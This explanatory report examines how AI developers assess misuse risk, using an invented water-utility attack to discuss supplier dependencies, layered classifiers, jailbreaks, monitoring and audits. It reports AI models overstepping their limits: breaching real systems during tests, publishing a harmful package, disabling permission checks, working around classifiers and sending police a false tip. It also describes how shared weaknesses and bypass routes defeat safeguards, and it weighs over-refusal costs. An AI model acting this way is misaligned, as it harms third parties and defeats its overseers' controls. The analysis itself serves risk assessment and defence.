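Critics of this kind of calculation can object that nobody knows whether a list of pathways is complete, and that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks far more reliable than it is. The objection is strong for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, the classical methods assume that analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI than for a reactor. They also find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, so an auditor would have little basis for failing a developer's choice of method.

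Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems. Even careful researchers have to leave some out. Murray and colleagues chose their nine attacks partly because such attacks were common in the past or seemed realistic, and they excluded attacks on critical infrastructure by amateur hackers. In their models, the only attackers of infrastructure are among the world's most capable cyber organisations, so none of the nine covers a small criminal group attacking water utilities.

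This could be a serious gap, because AI may matter most when it lets weaker attackers reach harder targets, and a list based on past attacks will tend to omit those cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with estimating the number of attempts at a new type of attack. If nobody has tried it, the number of attempts without AI is zero, so the developer cannot multiply that number to estimate attempts with AI.

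Wisakanto and colleagues defend their numbers by arguing that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks criminals would make 200 attempts a year in the water scenario can replace the 20 with 200 and get one extra event about every 7 years. The developer and the critic then know they disagree about the number of attempts and can look for evidence on it. If the developer had written only "low", the critic could not tell which assumption to dispute. Wisakanto and colleagues add that broad bands avoid claiming more precision than the evidence supports.

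This answers the complaint about false precision well if the developer publishes its ranges and reasons with the result. It answers the problem of missing pathways less well, because a critic can't correct an estimate that the developer never made. The developer should state that its total leaves out the risk from unlisted pathways, and name those it considered but excluded.

The developer can also ask people who have not seen its list to make their own by working backward from the harm, as some outside reviewers do. If they started from dry taps and found that the developer had missed a route through the chemical supplier, the 0.015 figure would cover only part of the risk to the region's water, even if all three of its inputs were correct.

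## What does safety depend on upstream of the model?

Before the developer lowers its estimate of the water attack's inherent risk to account for its safeguards, it has to examine what those safeguards depend on upstream.

An assessor who examines only the finished model can miss a problem in any of these. The model may have a flaw that no test triggers, or a faulty test may give a dangerous model a reassuring score. People may also reach the model by a route without safeguards, as Anthropic's contractors did while the bioweapon filters were off. The table gives an invented failure in the water case for each main dependency.

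| Dependency | What goes wrong | Resulting error in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone plants text that makes the model helpful to attackers who use a certain phrase | Tests without the phrase suggest the model refuses |
| Another company's base model | The developer builds its misuse filter on a model that knows little about pumps | The filter looks more reliable than it is |
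| Training and evaluation code | A bug counts crashed tests as blocked requests | The filter's score is too high |
| Cloud and hardware suppliers | A fault stops the filter while the model keeps running | The developer counts a control that is off |
| Business software | An intruder reads messages about which customers have weaker filters | The harm pathway omits this way in |
| Contractors | A contractor's employee shares access to an unfiltered model | The list of people with access is wrong |
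| Staff and AI agents | An AI agent rewrites the filter, and an employee approves the change without understanding it | The filter in use is no longer the one the developer tested |

More testing of the model would not reveal most of these failures. For example, if the evaluation code counts crashes as blocked requests, rerunning the evaluation will repeat the error.

Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had accessed three real organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a connection open. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found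 all three only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A developer's assessment should likewise treat every supplier's errors as the developer's own responsibility, because they can harm people just as much as the developer's own errors.

In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. AI developers also use public code, including security tools. Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026) describes an AI-powered bot that hijacked the public code of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The security company CrowdStrike has since named open-source packages, developers' identities and automated pipelines as possible weak points in AI supply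 chains, according to the newsletter The Deep View.

Safety depends on contractors because of the access they have. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used that access to reach the model, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. If the developer in the water case treated restricted release as a control, that control would also depend on every contractor with a login.

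### How a supplier of sales software becomes part of the risk

A supplier can affect an AI developer's security even if its product has nothing to do with AI. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that it had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems under a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. Cathedral's AI agents then took under 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software.

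*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they also reached contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code, its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), or customers' conversations with Claude.

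The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic told the Washington Post its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic also says Cathedral overstated the national-security implications and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

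Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to companies and the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post, called them serious and said Anthropic could have done much better.

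Nothing on the list would by itself help criminals attack a water utility. But an intruder might learn from internal messages who can change a safeguard or which customers are exempt from it, and could target them next. The danger depends on how well a company separates its business systems from the systems that run its models. It is unclear whether Cathedral tried to cross that boundary, so the incident is weak evidence about how well the separation works. According to Infobae, researchers who entered OpenAI's systems in July got from a public forum to the company's internal code.

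Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. That was sensible, but a supplier's confirmation is itself a claim that needs checking. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the routes are closed.

### Research code that nobody may fully understand

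Developers increasingly depend on work by their own AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. In these tasks, the AI does most of the work from a broad request, and a person supervises and approves the result, possibly without understanding it.

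Suppose an AI agent wrote the evaluation code in our invented example, which counts crashes as blocked requests. If the employee who approved the code never understood how it counted, nobody at the company could vouch for the filter's score. Anthropic's policy raises the more worrying possibility that AI systems inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their safety.

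Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining human attention in 2,135 open-source code repositories. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI use, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. By the end of that period, 17% of code changes showed traces of AI, which is a minimum because many AI users leave no trace.

| Measure | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
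| Code submitted by regular contributors | Baseline | Median increase of 183% |
| Changes with a human review, no AI detected | About 80% | About 80% |
| Changes with a human review, high-volume automated accounts | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | Baseline | 36% of baseline |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | Baseline | 46% of baseline |

People still reviewed most ordinary changes. Review rates were typically 8.1 percentage points lower where there were traces of AI, but that gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor. Comments changed more than review rates did. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more lines.

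Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since reviewers may write fewer because automated tools already catch the trivial mistakes. Open-source projects may also differ from private laboratories, and the figures for automated accounts come from only 42 accounts. The fall is smaller, to a median of 40%, in repositories that were active throughout. The study is reasonable evidence that human review is under strain, but it can't show how well anyone at a leading AI company understands its code.

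Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that directly with "comprehension audits". An independent auditor with long-term access to the company picks and studies a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting like an oral exam, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

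Each important aspect of the work must have at least one team member who can answer questions about it adequately. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and a good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can reliably do that. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem or wins an appeal. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

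The auditors would check a sample of contributions. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Random sampling on this scale suits a company where understanding is declining everywhere, but it offers much less protection against one badly understood component in a critical place. If that component were one of 1,000 contributions, 17 random audits would have a 1.7% chance of including it. The auditors would therefore also have to choose some work for its importance, as the proposal allows.

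Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and nobody had piloted them when the paper appeared in October 2026. The paper describes the grading standards as immature and suggests a first trial without binding restrictions. A team could understand a component well and still overlook sabotage by an AI agent. Some researchers would rather have AI review other AI's work, but Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this to be adequate.

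### How ordinary audits treat suppliers

Auditors in other industries have standard ways of dealing with suppliers. When a company provides a service such as payroll, its customers often want assurance about its controls. An auditor examines those controls and writes what American accountants call a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The company has to decide how the report will treat the company's own suppliers.

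Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests controls at both the company and the supplier, and the opinion covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the supplier's controls. The company must still describe what the supplier does and which controls it expects the supplier to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Either way, the report lists controls that customers must run themselves, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave.

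The inclusive method gives better evidence but needs the supplier's cooperation. Linford & Co, an audit firm, describes a financial startup that wanted to use this method but whose cloud provider didn't support outside testing. The provider's own report was too general to rely on, so the startup carved the provider out and strengthened its own monitoring. An AI developer could easily face the same problem with a much larger cloud company.

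A carve-out is reasonable if someone else has examined the supplier properly and the customer has read the resulting report, but customers can easily file the report without checking it. The audit firm Schellman advises companies to check whether the supplier's auditor noted any exceptions, which controls the report leaves to customers, and whether the company performs those controls effectively.

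In the water case, a carve-out could hide a whole pathway. Suppose the developer gives verified security firms a weaker misuse filter so that they can test utilities' defences. (Anthropic's policy also allows exemptions from some filters for trusted users.) The developer uses an outside verifier to check applicants. The verifier's audit report is clean, but it states that customers must review any doubtful match themselves. The developer assumes that the verifier rejects doubtful applicants.

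The criminal group applies under another company's name. The identity firm marks the match as doubtful, but nobody at the developer reviews it, and the group gets the weaker filter. Both auditors did the work they had agreed to do, but neither tested how the developer handled doubtful matches. The identity firm's auditor had no reason to, and the developer's auditor excluded the identity firm from its audit and checked only that the developer had a current report on it.

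The purpose of the supplier's audit matters too. An older American standard, *AT 801 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization*, covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. Under it, an auditor could properly conclude that a supplier's controls are adequate for that purpose without considering whether their failure could help somebody cut off a region's water.

Management can't divide up responsibility this way in an examination of an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, where it is responsible for all the controls, according to a comparison published by the U.S. Department of Labor (2022). An AI developer could apply the same rule to its harm pathways. It might still carve out a supplier's internal workings, but it would have to show who had tested each control on the pathway, including the handover between companies.

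### What to record in a dependency register

A dependency register is a list of the things that a system and its safeguards rely on, with enough detail for someone to check each one. The professional association ISACA, in ISACA's *Subservice Organization Management*, treats a supplier as an extension of the enterprise, which is a useful starting point. For catastrophic risk, the developer also has to connect each dependency to a harm pathway. An invented entry for the identity firm might look like this:

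| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | Head of customer access |
| Controls that rely on it | The rule that only verified security firms get the weaker filter |
| Steps in the harm pathway | Getting access to the model; getting useful help from it |
| What it can read, change or switch off | It can mark an applicant as verified |
| Evidence, date and exclusions | Auditor's report from March; excludes the handling of doubtful matches |
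| Controls the developer must run | Review every doubtful match; nobody has tested this |
| Its own suppliers | A business register, and the cloud company that also hosts the misuse filter |
| Warning sign and fallback | A rise in doubtful matches; return new customers to the full filter |
| Next review | In six months, or after a breach, a new supplier or a change in access |

One field records what each supplier can read, change or switch off, so that the developer doesn't judge suppliers only by their purpose. Sales software may seem harmless, but an intruder who compromises it can use whatever access it has. Another field lists each supplier's own suppliers, which shows that one cloud failure could disable both the identity check and the filter.

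If the developer doesn't know something about a dependency, it should write "unknown" in the register instead of leaving the dependency out. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the register with payment records, lists of active accounts and an inventory of installed software. Payment records alone would miss free open-source code, and a list of accounts might not reveal an AI agent working under an employee's name.

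## Which controls prevent the harm, and can they fail together?

Once the developer knows what its safeguards depend on, it can assign each preventive control to the step of the harm pathway it should stop. In the water case, most of the controls act on the first two steps, where the criminals get access to the model and then get useful help from it. The developer has little power over what happens inside the utility.

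| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal: the model itself declines | Plain requests for help with an attack | Requests designed to get around the training | The share of harmful test requests that the model refuses |
| Classifiers: separate AI systems that check requests and answers | Many requests that get past the model's training | Requests that look harmless; traffic that bypasses the classifier | Automated tests, attacks by experts, prizes for outsiders who find flaws |
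| Verified access | Strangers using a less restricted model | Dishonest customers who pass the check; stolen credentials | Vetting rules and lists of approved users |
| Limits on tools and permissions | An AI agent acting beyond its task | Attackers who use the model's advice on their own machines | Settings, and tests of the closed environments where agents run |
| Protection of model weights | Theft of the model | Misuse of the hosted model | A list of security measures and the attackers they should stop |
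| Staged release | Most people's access to a new model until its safeguards are ready | Misuse by the first users; rivals' models | The list of first users and the conditions for wider release |

Classifiers, identity checks and limits on hosted tools run on the developer's servers, so they protect only the hosted model. Anyone who obtains the weights, whether published or stolen, can run the model without these controls and weaken its trained refusals with further training. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't count these controls in the entry, however well they performed in tests.

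### Refusals and classifiers

Attackers often get past trained refusal with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards. A "universal" jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that many effective universal jailbreaks were public and worked against the refusals of most AI models. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

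Classifiers add a layer that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. Anthropic has published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block on Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5. The list includes using computers to sabotage physical processes such as water supply. It also includes security tests of industrial control systems, which honest engineers run too, because the classifier can't determine who has permission. These classifiers don't cover social engineering without malware, though other classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. In the invented fault tree, tricking an employee was one of two ways into the utility's office network. The developer would have to find another control for that route or record it as open.

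Evidence about classifiers goes out of date. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report drew partly on large-scale human attacks against earlier versions of its classifiers, and the company has changed them repeatedly since. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that the classifiers guarding against known chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as the first ones. An auditor could check that promise only if the company had kept the original tests or could run both versions against the same attacks.

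### Access, permissions, weights and release

Some users need answers that the classifiers would block, so developers exempt them. In February, one life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's biological classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting US government staff with security clearances. Anthropic vets these customers by hand. It thought it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would get approved or steal an approved customer's key, and it expected to grant more exemptions over time.

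Limits on tools work only if agents can't switch them off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that its newer model still worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks, though in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

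The water criminals could avoid many such limits by running code the model writes on their own computers. The developer should therefore count a limit on tools as a control only against attacks that need the tools it hosts.

Anthropic lists ten measures to protect model weights from theft, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. They are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. As rud.is notes, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six, so a public reader can't tell how much to rely on any of them. The water criminals are among the attackers the measures are meant to stop. They might still get the weights from a more capable thief, though Anthropic considers that unlikely.

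Strengthening one control can also lead attackers to test another. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and other defences make it harder to misuse the hosted model. An assessor who tightened the identity check in the water entry should therefore reconsider the estimate for theft.

Staged release can give defenders time. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners, including those in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It released the same weights to the public as Fable 5, with stricter classifiers. The protection weakens as more people get access, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic planned to expand access to Mythos gradually. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet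 and Opus models. This is only weak evidence that restricting the strongest models helps, because the strongest models had been available for less time and the report can't include undetected misuse.

### When a layer counts

Defence in depth means arranging several controls so that harm requires all of them to fail. In a method called layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers count a control only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective control can stop the accident in question. An independent control still works after the event that starts the accident, even if the other controls fail. An auditable control leaves evidence that lets someone check how often it fails.

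For example, an alarm and an automatic shut-off valve on a chemical tank may both take their reading from the same sensor. A broken sensor then disables both, so engineers count them as one layer rather than two.

The developer in the water case can apply the same rule. The developer has not shown that a classifier is effective if it has never been run on a request about pumps. An identity check and a classifier are not independent if approval by the identity firm also turns the classifier off. An auditor who can't see a confidential safeguard's test results has no basis for giving it credit, even if it works well.

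### The water attack with two layers

Suppose the developer has one filter for requests and another for the model's answers. In this invented example, the first filter misses 10% of the criminals' attempts to get help, and the second misses 30% of those. If the filters are independent, 3% of attempts pass both:

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

Now suppose that 5% of attempts defeat both filters through a weakness they share. The remaining 95% face the two filters as before:

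0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785

The share that passes is 7.85%, more than two and a half times the first estimate. Most of it comes from the shared weakness, so improving one filter helps less than the developer might expect. The next table, again with invented figures, shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 7.85% |
| Second filter misses 15% instead of 30% | 6.4% |
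| Shared weakness affects 2.5% of attempts instead of 5% | 5.4% |
| Add a third filter that misses 30% and has the same weakness | 5.9% |
| Add a third filter that misses 30% but doesn't have the weakness | 2.4% |

However many filters the developer adds, the share can't fall below 5% if they all have the same weakness.

Testing the filters separately would hide the problem. With the shared weakness included, the first filter misses 14.5% of all attempts and the second, tested alone, misses 33.5%. A developer that multiplied these rates would report that 4.9% of attempts pass both filters, when the true figure is 7.85%. To find the true figure, the developer has to test the filters together, or test the second one on attempts that have already passed the first, of which it would miss 54%.

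The percentages also have to describe whole attempts, in which a group may send many requests. If a single request had a 7.85% chance of passing, and each try were independent, a group that tried ten times would have a 56% chance of getting through at least once. A developer that tests single requests therefore can't use the result directly in a calculation about criminal groups.

### How layers come to share a weakness

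The two filters could share a weakness because the developer trained them on the same example attacks, so an attack unlike any of those examples might get past both. If the developer also built both filters on the same model, both may misclassify the same technical request. Using a different model for the second filter helps only if the two models make different mistakes, which the developer has to test.

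Controls at different steps can also fail together. Anthropic points out that where harm takes several steps, a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many tasks, is more likely to cover every step. Suppose the developer uses one classifier to block help with entering the office network, reaching the pump controls and cutting off the water. Each step has a control, but a universal jailbreak could defeat the classifier at all three.

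Administrators can disable several controls with one setting. In the contractor incident, a setting meant only for internal use turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters. About 50,000 people had access through the affected platforms, and The Next Web reports that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those vendors' checks could not have stopped even attackers with basic technical skills. The people whose requests bypassed the filters had therefore been poorly vetted, and a risk assessment that counted the filters and the vetting as two layers of protection would have overstated both.

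One stolen credential can have the same effect. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, an early version of its most capable model. For about two weeks, the key let them get past the access control and reach that model. The biological classifiers did not block requests made through this route, so nobody needed a jailbreak to get past them. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

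Mowshowitz concludes from the contractor platforms that if someone claims to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance that they avoided them altogether. Better classifiers would not have helped in either incident. Anthropic sends identical test prompts to its own servers, Amazon's and Google's to check that the classifiers block the same content on each. It described this check in February, while the contractors' filters were still off, so the check had not revealed the gap.

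Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit related flaws, so a fix for one jailbreak may also stop others that nobody has reported.

### What published tests have found

The published results for Anthropic's layered safeguards are encouraging. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, outsiders found two jailbreaks that each worked only on a specific task, but no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its "critical" category.

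The developer in the water case could not use the 5.4% as its own figure. Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks. Real criminals might succeed less often than the automated attacks because their task is harder, or more often because they have more time. If both models faced similar attacks, the tenfold improvement is stronger evidence than the percentage.

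Anthropic had expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for biological weapons to be available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none since introducing the classifiers in May 2025. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

Anthropic considers brief gaps tolerable partly because it expects an inexperienced attacker to need weeks or months of help to make a biological weapon. That argument may not apply to the water attack, because a gap of a few hours could be enough if the criminals needed the model's help with only one difficult step.

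Finding no flaws is also weak evidence of safety if the search was limited. Anthropic's biological bounty programme paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and attracted more than 100 active participants a month, but they worked on only eight harmful questions. The company acknowledges that the programme would be less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find.

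Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI treats a system as safe because its developer found no problems before release. Aerospace engineers test aircraft thoroughly, but their case for safety also rests on decisions made throughout the design. They warn that a safety case without this basis in design can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. For the water entry, the developer should report how rarely testers defeated the filters and also explain why it expects them to fail for different reasons.

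### Whether more layers always help

There is a good argument for adding layers whenever possible. A new filter that can only block requests can't increase the share of attacks that pass if the developer changes nothing else. Even a poor filter stops some attackers, and when the harm is large enough, a small reduction in risk may matter a lot.

But filters also block honest users. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and that each filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests it checks. The first filter stops 90 malicious requests and wrongly blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. If the filters are independent, the second stops seven more malicious requests and wrongly blocks about 99,000 more harmless ones. The second filter therefore blocks about 14,000 harmless requests for each malicious request it stops.

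Anthropic has accepted a high rate of wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. In cybersecurity, it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than the less capable Opus 5.

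Refusing legitimate requests can reduce safety as well as convenience. An engineer who wants to test a water utility's control systems may need the same help as a criminal. If the classifier refuses both, the engineer may miss a flaw that the criminal later finds by other means. Verified access can solve this problem, but it creates more exemptions for attackers to exploit. A stricter classifier can therefore leave the developer more dependent on its identity check.

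False confidence may be the most serious consequence. Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile safeguards can lead developers to release models without a lasting reduction in risk. In the invented example, a developer that believed its filters were independent might accept an expected pass rate of 3% and release a more capable model, although 7.85% of attempts would pass. It might also weaken the first filter to reduce complaints, expecting the second to catch what the first missed. The entry should therefore record what each layer contributes when tested with the others, and the developer should repeat those tests before relaxing any layer.

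## How would misuse or a failed control be detected?

In the invented example, 7.85% of the criminals' attempts get past both of the developer's filters. The developer's next chance to prevent the water attack is to notice it in progress. A detective control lowers the risk only if someone notices the problem, decides what to do and acts before the harm is complete. Suppose the group needs three weeks of help from the model. If a monitor flags the group's account on day 2 and an employee closes it on day 7, the group loses two weeks of help. If nobody reads the flag until day 25, the group has already had all the help it needed, and the flag can only help investigators explain the outage.

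Four measures describe how well a monitor works:

- Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the monitor examines.
- The miss rate is the share of real cases, among those it examines, that it fails to flag.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Time to response runs from the start of the misuse or failure to the action that stops it.

A good score on one measure can hide a bad one on another. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of the routes to the model and catches 90% of the misuse it examines, and employees act on half of its correct flags in time. The developer could accurately report the 90% figure, but it would stop only 36% of attacks (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50).

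Companies can make their response look faster by measuring it only from when they learned of the misuse. Anthropic ended contractors' misuse of a stolen key 90 minutes after an outsider told the company about it, but The Next Web reports that the access route had been open for several weeks. An entry should give both the time before discovery and the time from discovery to the end of the misuse, because attackers can act throughout the first period.

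### Why most alarms are false

As an invented example, suppose the developer has a million active accounts in a month, and 20 of them belong to people planning serious attacks. A monitor flags 95% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 19 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 530 is correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about ten full-time reviewers, who will spend nearly all their time on harmless accounts.

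The developer could add a second monitor that examines only the flagged accounts. If it keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, the reviewers receive about 117 accounts, of which 17 are dangerous. That is a manageable number, but the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

Anthropic used two stages like this to search roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

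Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search, in July. It had used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set that contained an incident from January. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR. A better judge of the selected transcripts would not have found the incident, because the agent had not selected the transcripts that contained it.

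People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use longer. By spring 2026, the flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An auditor should therefore sample the warnings that reviewers dismissed as well as those they acted on.

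### What to watch, and who can stop it

The developer in the water case has to watch more than its customers. It might arrange its monitoring like this:

| What it watches | Warning sign | Who receives the alert | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Questions about pump controls spread over several linked accounts | Misuse team | Suspend the accounts and warn the utilities |
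| The AI's own actions | An agent contacts a system outside its task | Engineer on duty | End the task |
| Internal use by staff and agents | Someone turns off an agent's permission checks | Security team | Withdraw access and reverse the change |
| Storage of model weights | An unusual amount of data leaves | Security team | Cut the connection |
| The controls themselves | More requests reach the model than the filter has checked | Engineer on duty | Close that route until the filter works |

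The last column matters because an alert is of little use to someone without the authority to act on it. If only a senior executive can close a route, and the alert arrives on a Friday night, the criminals may be able to keep using it all weekend. Closing their account won't remove them from a utility's network if they are already inside, so the misuse team needs the utilities' contact details.

Some monitoring systems act before a person decides what to do. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, so blocking first is safer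 where an interruption does little harm, as in a test. Blocking customers first would be much harder to justify if it meant suspending 10,000 innocent accounts a month.

Much monitoring still happens after the activity has finished. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts once the tests were over. A company that reviews 5% of its transcripts has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one, however good its reviewers are. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal work by AI agents. Its policy sets a more ambitious goal, called "eyes on everything", of keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. An auditor should treat this as a plan until the company can show which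 activities the logs cover.

The developer has to detect a theft of model weights while it is happening, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A limit on outgoing data slows the thief down. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour (both invented figures), the security team would have about four days to notice. Without the limit, the thief might finish copying the weights before a monitor raised the alarm.

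A monitor can also mislead people when a control is off, because a filter that has stopped running reports no blocked requests, just as it would on a day when nothing needed blocking. This is one reason a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which affected 133 million conversations, can last for months. The developer can detect such a gap by comparing the number of requests that reached the model with the number the filter checked. If 10 million requests reached the model and the filter checked 9.6 million, someone has to find out what happened to the other 400,000. The first count must come from the model's own servers, since a count taken at the filter would also miss the unchecked requests.

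*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access examine how companies monitor their own AI agents. The evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about the murder, where the model filled in a form as if it were a possible witness. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description", but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described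 no suspect.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later. It told the police on October 7 and published an account on October 9.

Part of the failure in this case was a gap in the model's instructions. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules could have passed the tip as permitted. To catch it, the monitor would have had to check for something broader, such as whether the model had sent false information to a real organisation.

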